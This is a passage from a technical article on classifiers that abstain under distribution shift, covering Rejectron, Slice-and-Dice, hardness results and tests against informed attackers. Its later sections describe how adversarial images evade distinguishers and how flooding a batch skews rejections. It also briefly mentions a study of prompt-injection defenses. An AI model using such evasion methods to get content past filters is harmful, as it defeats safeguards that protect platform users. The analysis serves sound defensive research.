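The lower weight also means that Rejectron may reject some of its training inputs. But c always scores at least zero, because h itself would score zero. So the share of the batch newly rejected in each round is at least Λ times the share of the source sample newly rejected in that round. The batch shares add up to at most 1, so Rejectron rejects at most 1/Λ of the source sample, here 40%. The weight plays the same role as the limit on the density ratio in the ideal rule, which also rejects at most 1/Λ of the source. The guarantees quoted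 earlier for this case are weaker because of loose constants in the step from the samples to fresh inputs.

### Disagreement over a sequence of decisions

Goel and colleagues apply the same idea to a machine that learns to imitate an expert, such as a car that learns from human drivers. The learner is given the expert's actions in the source environment, but in the target environment it is given only the situations the expert passed through. Running Rejectron separately at every step would work, but the number of examples needed would grow with the square of the number of steps.

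Their algorithm, SeqRejectron, instead follows one policy that fits the demonstrations and compares it with a small set of other policies, called validators, that also fit them. It stops as soon as any validator would act differently. It misses a mistake only if the expert's true policy departs from the chosen policy before any validator does.

Goel and colleagues show that a few validators are enough, regardless of how many steps a run has or how many policies are in the class. Suppose someone draws the true policy from some distribution, and the learner draws 20 validators from the same distribution. The 21 policies are interchangeable, so on any run the chance that the true one departs strictly before all the others is at most 1 in 21. A minimax argument then gives a way to choose validators that achieves the same bound on average over the recorded runs, whichever policy is the true one.

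When policies choose their actions at random, two of them may differ slightly at every step even though no single difference is alarming. In that case, SeqRejectron adds up the differences and stops when the total exceeds a limit.

### URejectron: the same search without labels

URejectron chooses which inputs to accept without using the training labels or the predictor. In each round, it looks for a pair of classifiers in C that agree on the source sample and disagree on as many accepted target inputs as possible. It rejects the inputs on which they disagree, and stops when no such pair would lead it to reject more than an additional fraction ε of the target inputs.

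On the four points, one suitable pair is a line that labels both u and v positive and a line that labels u positive and v negative. They agree on ±u and disagree on ±v, so their gain is one half, and URejectron rejects ±v. In the next round, any pair that disagreed on ±u would also disagree on the source sample, and the penalty would outweigh the gain, so URejectron stops. It reaches the same result as Rejectron without using the label of u.

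The proof needs only one change. Since h and f agree on the source sample, they always form a candidate pair. If h were wrong on more than ε of the batch, this pair would gain more than ε, and URejectron could not stop. The result applies to any h in C that fits the labels, so the hospital can train the predictor separately. Goldwasser and colleagues also recommend the method for problems with more than two labels.

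URejectron is literally a distinguisher, but unlike an ordinary one, it searches the class of all regions where two classifiers in C disagree. To find the best pair of classifiers, it labels the source inputs 0 and the accepted target inputs 1, gives each source input n + 1 times the weight, and minimizes errors. Because it optimizes over pairs, it needs a more powerful ERM than Rejectron does.

URejectron also rejects inputs that it could safely keep. In a version of the blood marker example with two more clusters, 40% of target inputs lie between 0.800 and 0.801, 30% between 0.500 and 0.501, and 20% between 0.200 and 0.201, while the other 10% are distributed like the source. The labels show that the true cutoff is near 0.5, so the predictor is certainly right about the clusters near 0.8 and 0.2. URejectron has no labels, so it must allow for a cutoff in any of the gaps. The table gives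 the highest possible target error at a tolerance of 5%.

| Method | Rounds of rejection | Source rejection | Target rejection | Target error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rejectron | 1 | 0.1% | 30% | 0% |
| URejectron | 3 | 0.3% | 90% | 0% |
| URejectron, stopped after one round | 1 | 0.1% | 40% | 30% |

In the last row, URejectron first rejects the largest cluster, where the predictor was right, and stops before reaching the only cluster where the predictor may be wrong.

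### What a single round leaves out

The plain distinguisher differs from URejectron in more than the number of rounds. It does not search for pairs of classifiers in C or use the weight Λ, and it has no stopping test to establish that few errors remain.

Using only one round matters less when the distinguisher is flexible. A decision tree could reject all three clusters in the blood marker example at once. But the proof of low target error no longer applies, because it requires f to be among the candidates, and a random forest that separates source from target is trained without using f. The plain distinguisher has no general guarantee on target error, even with unlimited data. If its class cannot represent the region where the predictor fails, errors remain and the procedure does not detect them. The hospital can still limit source rejection by calibrating the threshold, which preserves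 one of PQ learning's two guarantees.

The missing check could be added at the end, because the proof for Rejectron uses only the final set of accepted inputs. A hospital could therefore reject scans with a flexible distinguisher and then run step 2 of Rejectron once on the scans that remain. If no classifier in C scores above ε, the target error on the batch is at most ε.

This is less useful for large neural networks. Training a network does not reliably find the classifier with the fewest errors, so failing to find a serious disagreement is weak evidence that none exists. Also, if C contains every function that a large network can represent, some classifier in it probably fits all the training labels and still disagrees with h on almost any new input. Rejectron would then have to reject nearly everything, so excessive flexibility is again a problem, this time in the class of labeling rules.

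The published experiments test only the plain distinguisher, so it is unclear how much the full algorithms would improve on it in practice. One NeurIPS reviewer of the paper by Goldwasser and colleagues considered the plain distinguisher a naive baseline and asked for a comparison with several rounds of URejectron. The researchers left this to future work, but the reviewer was not satisfied and said a test on toy data should not take much effort. The reviewer also thought that thousands of near-identical copies were too easy to detect, and suggested blending pairs of misclassified images instead.

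These objections seem fair, and later work by one of the researchers did not settle them. *Theoretical Foundations of Adversarially Robust Learning* (Montasser, 2023) added an experiment in which the predictor had to tell even handwritten digits from odd ones. The source contained only the digits 0 to 5, and the target contained all ten. The method was highly accurate and rejected mostly the digits 6 to 9, but the experiment again used the simplest version of URejectron, and unfamiliar digits are fairly easy to detect.

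## Can the missed inputs be caught at a feasible computational cost?

Rejectron can catch inputs that a plain distinguisher misses, but in every round it needs an ERM to fit labels that contradict one another. For some classes, such as *parities*, this is far harder than ordinary training. A parity classifier checks a fixed subset of an input's bits and labels the input positive if an odd number of them are 1. When the labels are correct, each training example gives a linear equation (modulo 2) about which bits belong to the subset, and these equations can be solved quickly. If a small share of the labels are flipped at random, nobody knows an efficient way to find the subset, and several cryptographic systems rely on the problem being hard.

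Klivans and colleagues point out that Rejectron requires an ERM even when the source distribution is as simple as a Gaussian.

Kalai and Kanade's algorithm, Slice-and-Dice, makes PQ learning less demanding by replacing the ERM with a learner that only has to avoid one kind of error.

### How Slice-and-Dice works

The algorithm first trains a predictor h on the labeled source inputs. It then divides all inputs into those that h labels negative and those that h labels positive, and processes the two parts separately. For the negative part, it does the following:

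1. If less than a fraction ε of the source falls in this part, reject the whole part.
2. Otherwise, build an artificial data set. Half of it consists of source inputs from this part with their true labels, nearly all of which are negative. The other half consists of target inputs from this part that are still accepted, all labeled positive.
3. Train a classifier that labels almost none of the negative examples positive and, within that limit, labels as many of the target inputs positive as possible.
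4. Reject the inputs in this part that the classifier labels positive, and return to step 2.
5. Stop when at most a fraction ε of the target is still accepted in this part, or when the newest classifier flags less than ε/2 of what remains.

The positive part works the same way with the labels swapped.

### Why the split helps

Suppose h labels u and v positive among the four points on which the plain distinguisher failed. The positive part then contains u and v, and the negative part contains −u and −v. A line through the origin can separate the two points within each part, so the algorithm rejects ±v and keeps ±u.

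The split also solves the blood marker example, in which 30% of the target fell between 0.500 and 0.501. The predictor labeled this gap negative, so the gap is at the top of the negative part, and a cutoff at 0.500 now flags only the gap in that part. This rejects 0.1% of the source, whereas a single cutoff for all inputs had to reject half of it.

The split works in general because the true labeling rule f can serve as the distinguisher. In the negative part, h is wrong on exactly the inputs that f labels positive. Flagging those inputs catches every mistake there, and the only source inputs flagged are ones that h also gets wrong. Without the split, f would flag every positive source input, including those h labels correctly. A class that contains f therefore always contains a good distinguisher for each part, even if it has none for the inputs as a whole.

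A very flexible distinguisher has less to gain from the split. Within each part, the split only multiplies the density ratio by a constant, so the ideal ranking of the inputs stays the same.

### How many rounds it takes

Every round except the last rejects at least a fraction ε/2 of the target inputs still accepted in the part. After j rounds, the share of the target that remains is at most

(1 − ε/2)^j ≤ e^(−jε/2),

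which falls to ε by the time j reaches M = (2/ε)·ln(1/ε). For ε = 5%, that is 120 rounds.

The algorithm lets each round's classifier flag at most ε/M of the source inputs that h labels correctly, or at most ε over M rounds. The classifiers may also reject the source inputs that h mislabels, so the source rejection rate is at most ε plus h's source error.

The stopping rule limits the target error. The learner in step 3 must flag nearly as many target inputs as any classifier in C that flags no negative examples, including f. So if the learner flags less than ε/2 of the remaining inputs, f labels at most about ε of them positive. These are the only mistakes h makes on the remaining inputs.

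To keep both rates below ε overall, Kalai and Kanade run each part with a tolerance of ε/4. For an overall limit of 5%, each part can take up to about 700 rounds, and each classifier may flag fewer than 2 in 100,000 source inputs. A hospital would need a very large source sample to check such a low rate. These are worst-case figures, and the two examples above need only one useful round per part. Rejectron needs at most 19 rounds at 5%, but each round requires solving a harder training problem.

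### Using ordinary classifiers

Kalai and Kanade suggest several ways to approximate the one-sided learner with standard software. One can give the source examples a much larger weight, train on only a small sample of the target inputs, use a classifier that penalizes false positives heavily, or flag only the inputs on which an ordinary classifier is most confident.

This last option is the plain distinguisher with a high threshold. A hospital could therefore try one round of Slice-and-Dice by training two distinguishers, one on scans that the predictor calls normal and one on scans that it calls abnormal. If the predictor calls a diseased lung normal, the first distinguisher compares that scan only with old scans that the predictor also called normal, not with old pneumonia scans it may resemble. But the hospital has to calibrate two thresholds, and each distinguisher has fewer scans to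 learn from.

This seems worth trying, but the guarantee doesn't cover the shortcuts. The paper is purely theoretical, so it doesn't show how much the split helps on real data.

### Reliable learning

The task in step 3 is called *reliable learning*. Kalai, Kanade and Mansour introduced it in 2012 for applications where avoiding one kind of error takes priority over almost everything else, such as spam filtering, where a genuine message should almost never be deleted. In this model, training and test inputs come from the same distribution, but the labels may be arbitrary, so no classifier in C has to fit them.

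A *positive reliable learner* returns, with probability at least 1 − δ, a classifier for which

false positive rate ≤ ε and false negative rate ≤ opt + ε.

Here opt is the lowest false negative rate of any classifier in C that makes no false positives. A negative reliable learner is defined the same way, with false positives and false negatives swapped. A class is reliably learnable if it has polynomial-time learners of both kinds.

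Slice-and-Dice turns reliable learners into a PQ learner. Kalai and Kanade also prove the converse by turning a PQ learner into a positive reliable learner:

1. Take the negative examples as the source, with their labels.
2. Take the positive examples as the target, without their labels.
3. Run the PQ learner on an equal blend of source and target, so that it is accurate on the source too.
4. Label an input positive if the PQ learner labels it positive or rejects it. Otherwise, label it negative.

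Let c* be the classifier in C that achieves opt. It makes no false positives, so it labels every source input negative and can serve as the true labeling rule. A false positive can occur only if the PQ learner rejects or misclassifies a source input, and both are rare. A false negative is a target input that the PQ learner accepts and labels negative. If c* also labels it negative, opt already includes it. Otherwise, the PQ learner disagrees with c* on an accepted target input, which is also rare.

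PQ learning and reliable learning are therefore equally hard, up to polynomial factors. No algorithm can PQ-learn a class efficiently if the class is not reliably learnable.

### Parities are easy, but conjunctions probably are not

A PQ learner for parities only has to reject the inputs whose labels the training data do not determine. Suppose the training data consist of 110, labeled positive, and 011, labeled negative. Adding the two bit by bit modulo 2 gives 101, and any parity that fits both labels must label 101 positive. The input 001 is not a sum of training inputs, so it could have either label, and the learner rejects it.

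This method makes no errors, does not use the target inputs, and rejects few source inputs. If inputs have N bits, then in any collection of n + 1 source inputs, at most N cannot be written as sums of the others. The method therefore rejects a fresh source input with probability at most N/(n + 1), which is about 1% for N = 100 and n = 10,000. Fitting parities to noisy labels appears to be hard, so PQ learning seems easier than the task Rejectron gives its ERM.

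*Conjunctions* label an input positive if it meets every condition on a list, such as "fever and cough and no vaccination". They are easy to learn from correctly labeled examples. But Kalai and Kanade show that an efficient PQ learner for conjunctions would also learn *DNF formulas*, which label an input positive if it satisfies at least one of several conjunctions. Whether an efficient algorithm can learn DNF formulas has been an open question since 1984.

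Suppose a formula has ten conjunctions and labels half of all inputs positive. None of the ten makes a false positive, and at least one covers a tenth of the positive inputs. A reliable learner must find a classifier about as good as that conjunction. If the classifier covers a tenth of the positives and labels everything else negative, it is right on 55% of inputs. *Boosting*, a standard technique for combining many classifiers that are each slightly better than guessing, can turn this small advantage into high accuracy.

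The best known algorithm for learning DNF formulas of polynomial size takes time exponential in about the cube root of the number of variables. Nobody has improved on it in more than two decades, according to *Low-Degree Learning from Localization Schemes* (2026). There is now stronger evidence that no efficient algorithm exists. In *Hardness of Learning Juntas and Decision Trees from Subexponential LWE*, Vardi (2026) proves that learning these formulas is hard if the *learning with errors* problem, the task of telling noisy linear equations apart from random ones, is hard enough. Much of modern cryptography relies on this problem being hard, but Vardi's proof needs it to resist even some algorithms that take far more than polynomial time. The result holds even when the label depends on only about log N of the N variables.

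Linear classifiers, or *halfspaces*, include conjunctions, so they are at least as hard to PQ-learn as conjunctions are. Klivans and colleagues note that PQ-learning halfspaces to accuracy ε is at least as hard as learning an intersection of about 1/ε halfspaces in the ordinary sense. No one knows a polynomial-time algorithm for learning an intersection of even two.

### Assuming a well-behaved source

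These hardness results apply to learners that must work for every source distribution. In *Tolerant Algorithms for Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift*, Goel, Shetty and colleagues (2024) instead assume a simple source, such as a Gaussian or uniformly random bits, and still allow any target distribution.

They also assume that every classifier f in the class lies between two polynomials of low degree,

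p_down(x) ≤ f(x) ≤ p_up(x) for every x,

and that the squared gap between these polynomials is small on average over the source. The learner doesn't know f. But if no low-degree polynomial is much larger on the accepted target inputs than on the source, the gap stays small on the target as well, and a predictor that is accurate on the source stays accurate. The algorithm therefore rejects inputs until this condition holds:

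1. Consider all low-degree polynomials whose average square on the source is at most 1, and find the one with the largest average square over the accepted target inputs. A computer can do this efficiently.
2. If this average is below a set limit, stop.
3. Otherwise, find a threshold above which the target has many times more probability than the source. Reject the inputs whose squared value exceeds it, and return to step 1.

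For example, suppose a blood measurement has an average square of 1 in the source, but a tenth of the target patients have values near 200. The average square in the target is then about 4,000, and the algorithm rejects these patients. But the constants in the theorem make the algorithm quite permissive. If source rejection may not exceed 10%, it does not act until the average square in the target is about 1,000 times that in the source.

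With a source rejection rate of at most ρ, the target error is at most ε plus a constant times λ/ρ. Here λ is the lowest combined source and target error of any classifier in the class, so it is zero under the basic assumptions.

Halfspaces show why this kind of filtering is necessary. If the boundary passes through the center of a Gaussian source, the learner can estimate its direction accurately from labeled examples. It then only has to reject a thin region near the boundary, which it can do without target inputs. But if the boundary is far from the center, nearly every training example has the same label, so the learner can't determine the boundary's direction. The target might lie far out on the other side. The filter ensures that few accepted inputs lie that far out in any direction.

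### Iterative Chow filtering

Requiring a small *squared* gap is a problem for DNF formulas, because squaring gives rare large gaps more weight. A gap of 10 on 0.1% of inputs adds 0.01 to the average gap but 0.1 to the average squared gap. Chandrasekaran and colleagues need only the average gap to be small, which polynomials of much lower degree can achieve. They require the source to be *hypercontractive*, which roughly means that low-degree polynomials rarely take values far above their average size. Gaussians and independent bits satisfy this.

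Like Slice-and-Dice, their filter handles the inputs that the predictor labels positive separately from those it labels negative. In each group, it looks for a low-degree polynomial whose average is much larger over the accepted target inputs than over the source inputs, and rejects the inputs where the polynomial is largest.

The rate of false positives, where the predictor outputs positive but f is negative, is at most the average of 1 − p_down over the inputs predicted positive. After filtering, this average on the accepted target inputs is at most about 1/ρ times its value on the source. The source value is close to the predictor's false positive rate there, because p_down is close to f. The same argument with p_up bounds the false negatives. Together, these give the bound quoted earlier, in which source errors are divided by the limit on source rejection.

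The filter cannot require the target averages to match the source averages. If the source is uniform between −1 and 1, the target is uniform between 0 and 1, and the predictor labels everything above 0 positive, it labels half of the source positive but all of the target. A learner that rejects little of the source has to accept almost all of this target. Limiting the ratio allows the learner to do so, because the ratio here is only 2.

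The running times of both algorithms are powers of N, the number of input variables. The table gives the order of the exponent, where s is the size of the tree or formula. The last three rows assume a fixed tolerance.

| Algorithm | True labeling rule | Source | Order of the exponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goel, Shetty and colleagues | One halfspace | Gaussian | log(1/ε) |
| Same | One halfspace, imperfect labels | Gaussian or uniform bits | 1/ε⁴ |
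| Same | Decision tree | Uniform bits | log(s/ε) |
| Same | DNF formula | Uniform bits | √s |
| Chandrasekaran and colleagues | DNF formula | Uniform bits | log² s |
| Same | Function of a few halfspaces | Log-concave, such as Gaussian | Constant |

These algorithms are efficient in theory, but many are unusable in practice. With ε = 0.1, an exponent of 1/ε⁴ is 10,000. For a formula with a million terms, the newer filter lowers the exponent from about 1,000 to about 200, ignoring constants, but neither algorithm could ever finish. There is also no reason to think that lung scans satisfy the assumptions. Chandrasekaran and colleagues leave open whether efficient PQ learning requires polynomials that bracket f.

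### Accepting or rejecting the whole batch

In 2024, researchers introduced a coarser model called *testable learning with distribution shift*, or TDS learning. A TDS learner either rejects the whole target or returns a predictor with a target error of at most ε. It must accept if source and target are the same. One can turn a PQ learner into a TDS learner by rejecting the whole target whenever the PQ learner would reject more than a small share of the inputs.

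Early TDS learners could reject the whole target because of a tiny shift. Goel, Shetty and colleagues used their filter to build TDS learners that accept targets whose total variation distance from the training distribution is at most order ε.

Klivans and colleagues prove that rejecting whole batches (TDS learning) is no easier than deciding input by input (PQ learning) when the source distribution can be anything. In that setting, any efficient TDS learner can be turned into an efficient PQ learner.

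Suppose a TDS learner accepts 99% of batches of 1,000 source inputs but only 49% of batches of 1,000 target inputs. If the inputs in a source batch are replaced with target inputs one at a time, the acceptance rate falls by 50 percentage points over 1,000 replacements, so at least one replacement lowers it by at least 0.05 points. If the other 999 inputs are fixed suitably, the TDS learner becomes a very weak distinguisher of whether the remaining input is from the source or the target.

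The next step is to combine many weak distinguishers. Ordinary boosting would give some inputs more weight than others. If the TDS learner then accepted the reweighted batch, its predictor would be accurate only for those weights. Klivans and colleagues instead use the weak distinguishers to divide the inputs into ever smaller regions, and run the TDS learner again in each region:

- If it accepts, its predictor handles that region.
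- If it rejects, it supplies another weak distinguisher, which divides the region further.
- If a region contains almost none of the source or almost none of the target, the division stops there. The PQ learner rejects the region in the former case and gives an arbitrary answer in the latter.

The running time is polynomial, but the proof divides the inputs over a number of levels that grows with the square of the batch size, reaching at least three million for batches of 1,000 and ε = 5%. The theorem is more useful for showing that TDS learning of halfspaces over arbitrary sources is as hard as PQ learning them, which explains why earlier TDS algorithms made assumptions about the source.

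### Asking for labels

Klivans and colleagues also give a PQ learner for halfspaces that makes no assumptions about the source or the target and runs in time polynomial in N, 1/ε and log(1/δ). However, it must be allowed to query the label of any point before it sees the target.

The learner asks for the labels of many random points, flips the sign of each point labeled negative, and averages the results. For a boundary through the origin, this average is almost exactly perpendicular to the boundary. The learner can then safely classify inputs that are far enough from the boundary.

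However, the source might lie almost entirely near the boundary, so the learner first stretches the space to put a reasonable share of the source inputs far from the boundary. It classifies those inputs, sets them aside, and repeats the process on the rest until at most about an ε fraction of the source is left. To classify a new input, it applies the same steps in order and rejects the input if none of them can classify it safely.

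With high probability, every answer the algorithm gives is correct. This meets Rivest and Sloan's strict 1988 requirement, which no learner could meet efficiently from random examples alone. But with 100 variables, the algorithm as written needs more than a billion labels per round, for up to about 1,200 rounds if ε = 0.1. Many of the points to be labeled would also be meaningless, because a doctor, for example, cannot diagnose a random combination of measurements that no patient has.

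### Knowing when to stop in a sequence of actions

SeqRejectron, the version for machines that imitate an expert, stops as soon as one of its validator policies would act differently from the chosen policy. Goel, Pei and Wang prove that, for deterministic policies, the stopping rate in the source and the excess cost in the target (as a share of the highest possible cost) are both at most of order √(log K/n), where K is the number of policies in the class and n is the number of recorded runs from each environment. The number of steps per run does not appear in the bound. For stochastic policies, the bound shrinks only as the inverse fourth root of the number of labeled runs.

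An efficient implementation is possible for deterministic policies, given a suitable training oracle, but no comparable method is known for randomized ones.

Goel, Pei and Wang therefore tested an approximation. They trained several policies on the same 30 demonstrations from the source and kept the most accurate as potential validators. When a validator triggered a stop, the expert took over. They chose the stopping threshold using only source data, aiming to stop in at most 5% of source episodes. The table shows how much of the gap between the imitator and the expert this method closed in the target.

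| Task | Change in the target | Gap closed | Source episodes stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 40% more mass | 99.8% | 2.4% |
| Crazy Climber | Harder game mode | 98% | 6.2% |
| Freeway | Harder game mode | 89% | 2.4% |
| Space Invaders | Harder game mode | 61% | 3.5% |
| BipedalWalker | 60% less motor torque | 51% | 1.6% |

It is less clear whether the theory's careful choice of validators explains these results. On Pendulum, the chosen validators left 0.2% of the gap, compared with 27% for validators picked at random from the same pool. On the other four tasks, random validators did about as well as the chosen ones, and so did a simple rule that stopped when enough of the pool disagreed with the imitator. Neither baseline is a distinguisher trained on source and target states, so the experiments do not show whether the plain method would have been enough.

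How the validators were trained mattered more. On BipedalWalker, validators trained to disagree with the imitator on target states closed 51% of the gap, while copies trained only on resampled demonstrations closed 16%. On an easier setting of Freeway, the expert took the same action in every training state, so the copies never disagreed and never triggered a stop.

SeqRejectron also helped little when the change did not lead to unfamiliar states. On BipedalWalker, it closed only 11% to 14% of the gap with a milder torque loss or added wind. SeqRejectron closed none of the gap when the walker was shoved once at the start, because the later states looked like those in training.

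## Does it hold against an attacker who knows about it?

A spammer can study a filter before deciding what to send. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that Rejectron limits the damage even if the attacker knows the training data, the predictor, the true labeling rule and the code that chooses what to reject. The proof depends on the order of moves. For a platform that filters explicit images, the game runs as follows:

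1. The platform draws n labeled training images from the source and trains the predictor h, which then stays fixed.
2. Users upload n ordinary images, which also come from the source.
3. The attacker looks at all of this and replaces any number of the uploaded images with any other images.
4. The platform receives the batch without labels and without knowing which images the attacker replaced. It runs Rejectron to choose the set S of images on which it will answer.

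The attacker cannot react to S, because the platform chooses it last. But Rejectron is deterministic, so the attacker can run it on trial batches and learn exactly what it would reject in each. The guarantee still holds if the attacker does this.

### Why errors and false rejections stay limited

No method can usefully limit the total number of rejections in this game, since the attacker may have replaced the whole batch. Goldwasser and colleagues instead limit *false rejections*, meaning rejected images that the attacker left unaltered. With probability at least 1 − δ, whatever batch the attacker sends, errors and false rejections each make up at most a share ε* of it, where

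ε* = √((2d/n)·log₂(2n)) + log₂(1/δ)/n.

For d = 10, n = 10,000 and δ = 0.05, this is the 17% given earlier. If the attacker replaces 3,000 of the 10,000 images, the platform gives at most about 1,700 wrong answers and rejects at most about 1,700 of the 7,000 unaltered images. It may also reject all 3,000 replacements.

Errors stay limited because the true labeling rule f is always among the classifiers that Rejectron considers. That part of the proof holds for any batch, including one that an attacker has filled.

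The attacker might instead try to make Rejectron reject ordinary images. But Rejectron never rejects the training images, and ordinary uploads come from the same source. The earlier counting argument covers every region that Rejectron could build, including any the attacker aims for. The only randomness in the proof is in steps 1 and 2, before the attacker acts.

URejectron has the same limits. Because it ignores the labels, these limits hold for every labeling rule in the class C at once. A platform could use one set S for two predictors, say one for nudity and one for violence, if both true labeling rules are in C.

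The attacker may even add training images, as long as their labels are correct and the platform's own n random images stay in the sample. These extra images can rule out other classifiers but never f. The platform only has to raise the weight Λ above the new number of training images.

Even when its conditions hold, the guarantee concerns shares of a batch, so it offers little protection against someone who needs a single illegal image to get through. *Reliable Abstention under Adversarial Injections* uses a similar standard for inputs that arrive one at a time, and notes that misclassifying one targeted input matters very little by that standard. The platform also has to choose S again for each batch, because a fixed S is open to the repeated mistakes described earlier.

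### What the proof needs

The counting argument works only if the class C has a limited VC dimension, because otherwise there are too many possible regions. With 63,000 images, for example, ε* reaches 100% at a VC dimension of about 1,900.

The platform also needs an exact ERM, because Rejectron may stop too early if the search misses a classifier that disagrees with h on many images.

Finally, f must be in C. If it isn't, the best achievable guarantees are weaker, as the section on source rejection explained. Klivans and colleagues show that an efficient learner that accepts or rejects whole batches would yield a PQ learner for this case too. As with the polynomial filters in the previous section, a source rejection rate of order η would give a target error of order λ/η, where λ is again the best classifier's combined error on source and target.

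Chandrasekaran and colleagues' filter relies on assumptions about the source instead of an exact ERM. However, their results and those of Klivans and colleagues are for inputs drawn at random from a target distribution. An attacker who picks each image after studying the predictor is harder to defend against.

### The traffic sign tests

Deep networks do not meet the first two conditions. Chen, Guo and colleagues (2021) tested the one-round distinguisher with them anyway in *Towards Adversarial Robustness via Transductive Learning*. They took ten kinds of sign from GTSRB, a collection of German traffic sign photographs, and added rotated, shifted and warped copies until they had 10,000 images of each. As the predictor, they trained ResNet18, a standard deep network, on 63,000 images. It classified 99.63% of a held-out set correctly.

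They then trained a distinguisher to tell the training images from a batch in which they had altered half the images to fool the predictor. They altered the images with two standard methods, PGD and CW. In a third batch, they also brightened the other half slightly.

| Batch | Predictor's accuracy on each half | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary signs and PGD images | 99.6% and 3.7% | The distinguisher worked as intended |
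| Ordinary signs and CW images | 99.6% and 0% | CW images got through and caused large errors |
| Brightened signs and PGD images | 98.9% and 3.7% | The distinguisher rejected every brightened sign |

Chen and colleagues plot the distinguisher's results without giving exact figures. If every image in the second batch were accepted, the platform would be wrong on about half of them.

The CW result is worse than it may look, because the images got past the distinguisher even though they were designed only to fool a predictor. The test was also favorable in one respect, because the researchers split the images at random after adding the copies. Many ordinary test images were therefore probably variants of photographs in the training set, which should make them easy to recognize as source images.

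The distinguisher failed differently on the brightened signs. Almost 99% of the answers it withheld would have been correct, but Chen and colleagues grant that the guarantee does not strictly cover this case. The theorem limits rejections of unaltered source images, and these images had been changed.

Chen, Wu and colleagues (2021) report the same results in a later version of the study, *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks Learned by Transduction*. They conclude that URejectron "can be broken in natural deep learning settings", despite its guarantees for classes of limited VC dimension.

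### When the attacker accounts for the distinguisher

Testing a defense only against attackers who ignore it makes it look safer than it is. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) makes this criticism of much academic work on attacks that hide instructions in the material a language model reads. The same problem arises with image classifiers. In the later paper by Chen and colleagues, one method that retrains the predictor on test inputs got 97.7% of altered digits right when the attacker ignored the retraining, but 0.5% when the attacker took it into account. Goldwasser and colleagues themselves point out that Carlini and Wagner bypassed all ten detection methods they studied in 2017.

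Palumbo, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Two Heads are Better than One*, ran such a test on the one-round distinguisher. They allowed only small alterations and measured the share of images handled without error, counting as errors both accepted images that the predictor misclassified and unaltered images that the distinguisher rejected. The score is therefore 100% minus the sum of the two quantities that the theorem limits.

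They compared the distinguisher with *adversarial training*, which trains the predictor on altered images, and with their own method, TLDR. They tested all three on handwritten digits (MNIST) and small photographs (CIFAR-10).

| Method | Digits without error | Digits rejected | Photographs without error | Photographs rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-round distinguisher | 72.1% | 27.4% | 14.5% | 0% |
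| Adversarial training | 89.7% | None | 44.8% | None |
| Adversarial training with rejection | 96.8% | 85.2% | 63.4% | 38.4% |
| TLDR | 97.2% | 12.6% | 73.9% | 20.8% |

The 14.5% is the distinguisher's best result on photographs across all the thresholds tested. It came from a threshold so high that the distinguisher never rejected anything and so contributed nothing to the result. Its predictor also scored far below the adversarially trained one, so the comparison probably reflects a difference between predictors as well.

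At low thresholds, the distinguisher rejected nearly every photograph and scored close to zero. Rejecting an altered image never counts as an error in this test, so the attacker must have left most of the photographs unaltered, and the low score came from rejecting those. Calibrating on held-out source images, with cross-fitting, is meant to prevent such false rejections, but it would not have stopped altered images from being accepted.

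When a batch arrives, TLDR trains a predictor on the labeled source images and the unlabeled batch, so that small alterations rarely change its answers. It withholds an answer if a small alteration could still change it, rather than using a distinguisher. Most of the benefit comes from rejection. Without rejection, the score on photographs falls from 73.9% to 51.6%, whereas leaving the batch out of the training objective lowers it only to 72.5%.

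TLDR needs a full training run before it can give its first answer, so it can't be used where answers are urgent. It is also designed for small alterations, so these results are weak evidence of how it would handle larger ones, such as a colored rectangle laid over a picture.

Palumbo and colleagues also prove that limiting the attacker to small alterations can remove the square root from the guarantee. Their bound on the sum of errors and false rejections is

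(d·log₂(2n) + log₂(1/δ))/n,

or about 1.5% for d = 10, n = 10,000 and δ = 0.05. It requires a classifier in C that stays correct under alterations two thirds as large as the attacker's. The algorithm behind the bound is too slow to use, though, and may fail to find a suitable classifier. TLDR is a practical approximation without the guarantee.

The theorem for Rejectron doesn't require secrecy, but secrecy can help in practice because an attacker cannot predict random choices that the defender makes after the batch arrives. Chen and colleagues found that repeating adversarial training with fresh randomness for each batch raised accuracy on altered CIFAR-10 photographs from 45.3% to 54.1%.

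No evaluation from 2025 or 2026 appears to have repeated these tests on distinguisher-based rejection. The recent work on it is mainly theoretical.

### Do the failures count against the theorem?

The tests do not contradict the theorem, because they did not meet its conditions. The researchers ran a single round, used networks too expressive for the counting argument to apply, and trained them with a procedure that is not an exact ERM. Under the theorem's conditions, Rejectron could not have accepted all the CW images. The predictor misclassified every one, so f would have disagreed with it on half the batch, and Rejectron would have continued.

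Small alterations are a special case of arbitrary ones, so a platform cannot dismiss them as a separate problem. Running all the rounds with the same networks would not restore the guarantee, because ResNet18 has about 11 million adjustable parameters and its VC dimension is almost certainly far above 1,900. At that size, the limit on false rejections is no longer meaningful.

The theorem applies to simpler classes of classifiers than the deep networks people use for lung scans and explicit images. It therefore gives a platform no reason to trust a plain distinguisher built from a deep network against a determined attacker, and the experiments are some evidence against trusting one. A fairer test of the theory would run every round of Rejectron with a simple class against an informed attacker.

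### What an attacker can do by filling the batch

The distinguisher learns from the batch, so an attacker who supplies part of the batch also supplies part of the distinguisher's training data. Calibrating the threshold on held-out source images gives some protection if the platform keeps those images secret. With 999 held-out images and a target rejection rate of 1%, as in the earlier example, the platform still rejects 1% of fresh source images on average, whatever the attacker puts in the batch. This holds only for images the attacker has never seen.

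The attacker can still influence which source images make up that 1%. Suppose medical photographs are 0.8% of the source, so a batch of 10,000 ordinary images contains 80 of them. The attacker adds 2,000 harmless medical photographs. Medical photographs now make up 17% of the batch, and their density ratio is about 22, while the ratio for everything else is 0.83. An ideal distinguisher ranks medical photographs highest, so the platform rejects all of them. Its source rejection rate is still 1%, but people who post medical photographs get no answers for them.

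The theorem has the same gap, since it limits the total number of false rejections but not how they are distributed. Goldwasser and colleagues warn that abstaining at different rates for different groups can be harmful. Rejectron is less vulnerable to this trick, because it rejects the medical photographs only if some classifier that fits the training labels disagrees with h on those photographs.

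Flooding the batch can also help an attacker get other images accepted. In the example, rejecting the medical photographs uses up most of the 1%, which leaves only 0.2% of the source for everything else. Another image may then pass if it resembles a different kind of source image and has a lower density ratio than the medical photographs. Flooding does not help with images unlike anything in the source, because rejecting those uses up none of the 1%.

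The calibration depends on keeping the held-out images secret. If the attacker knows them and fills the batch with near copies of ten of them, those ten will probably get very high scores. The threshold is the tenth-highest held-out score, so it rises too, and the platform rejects far fewer images.

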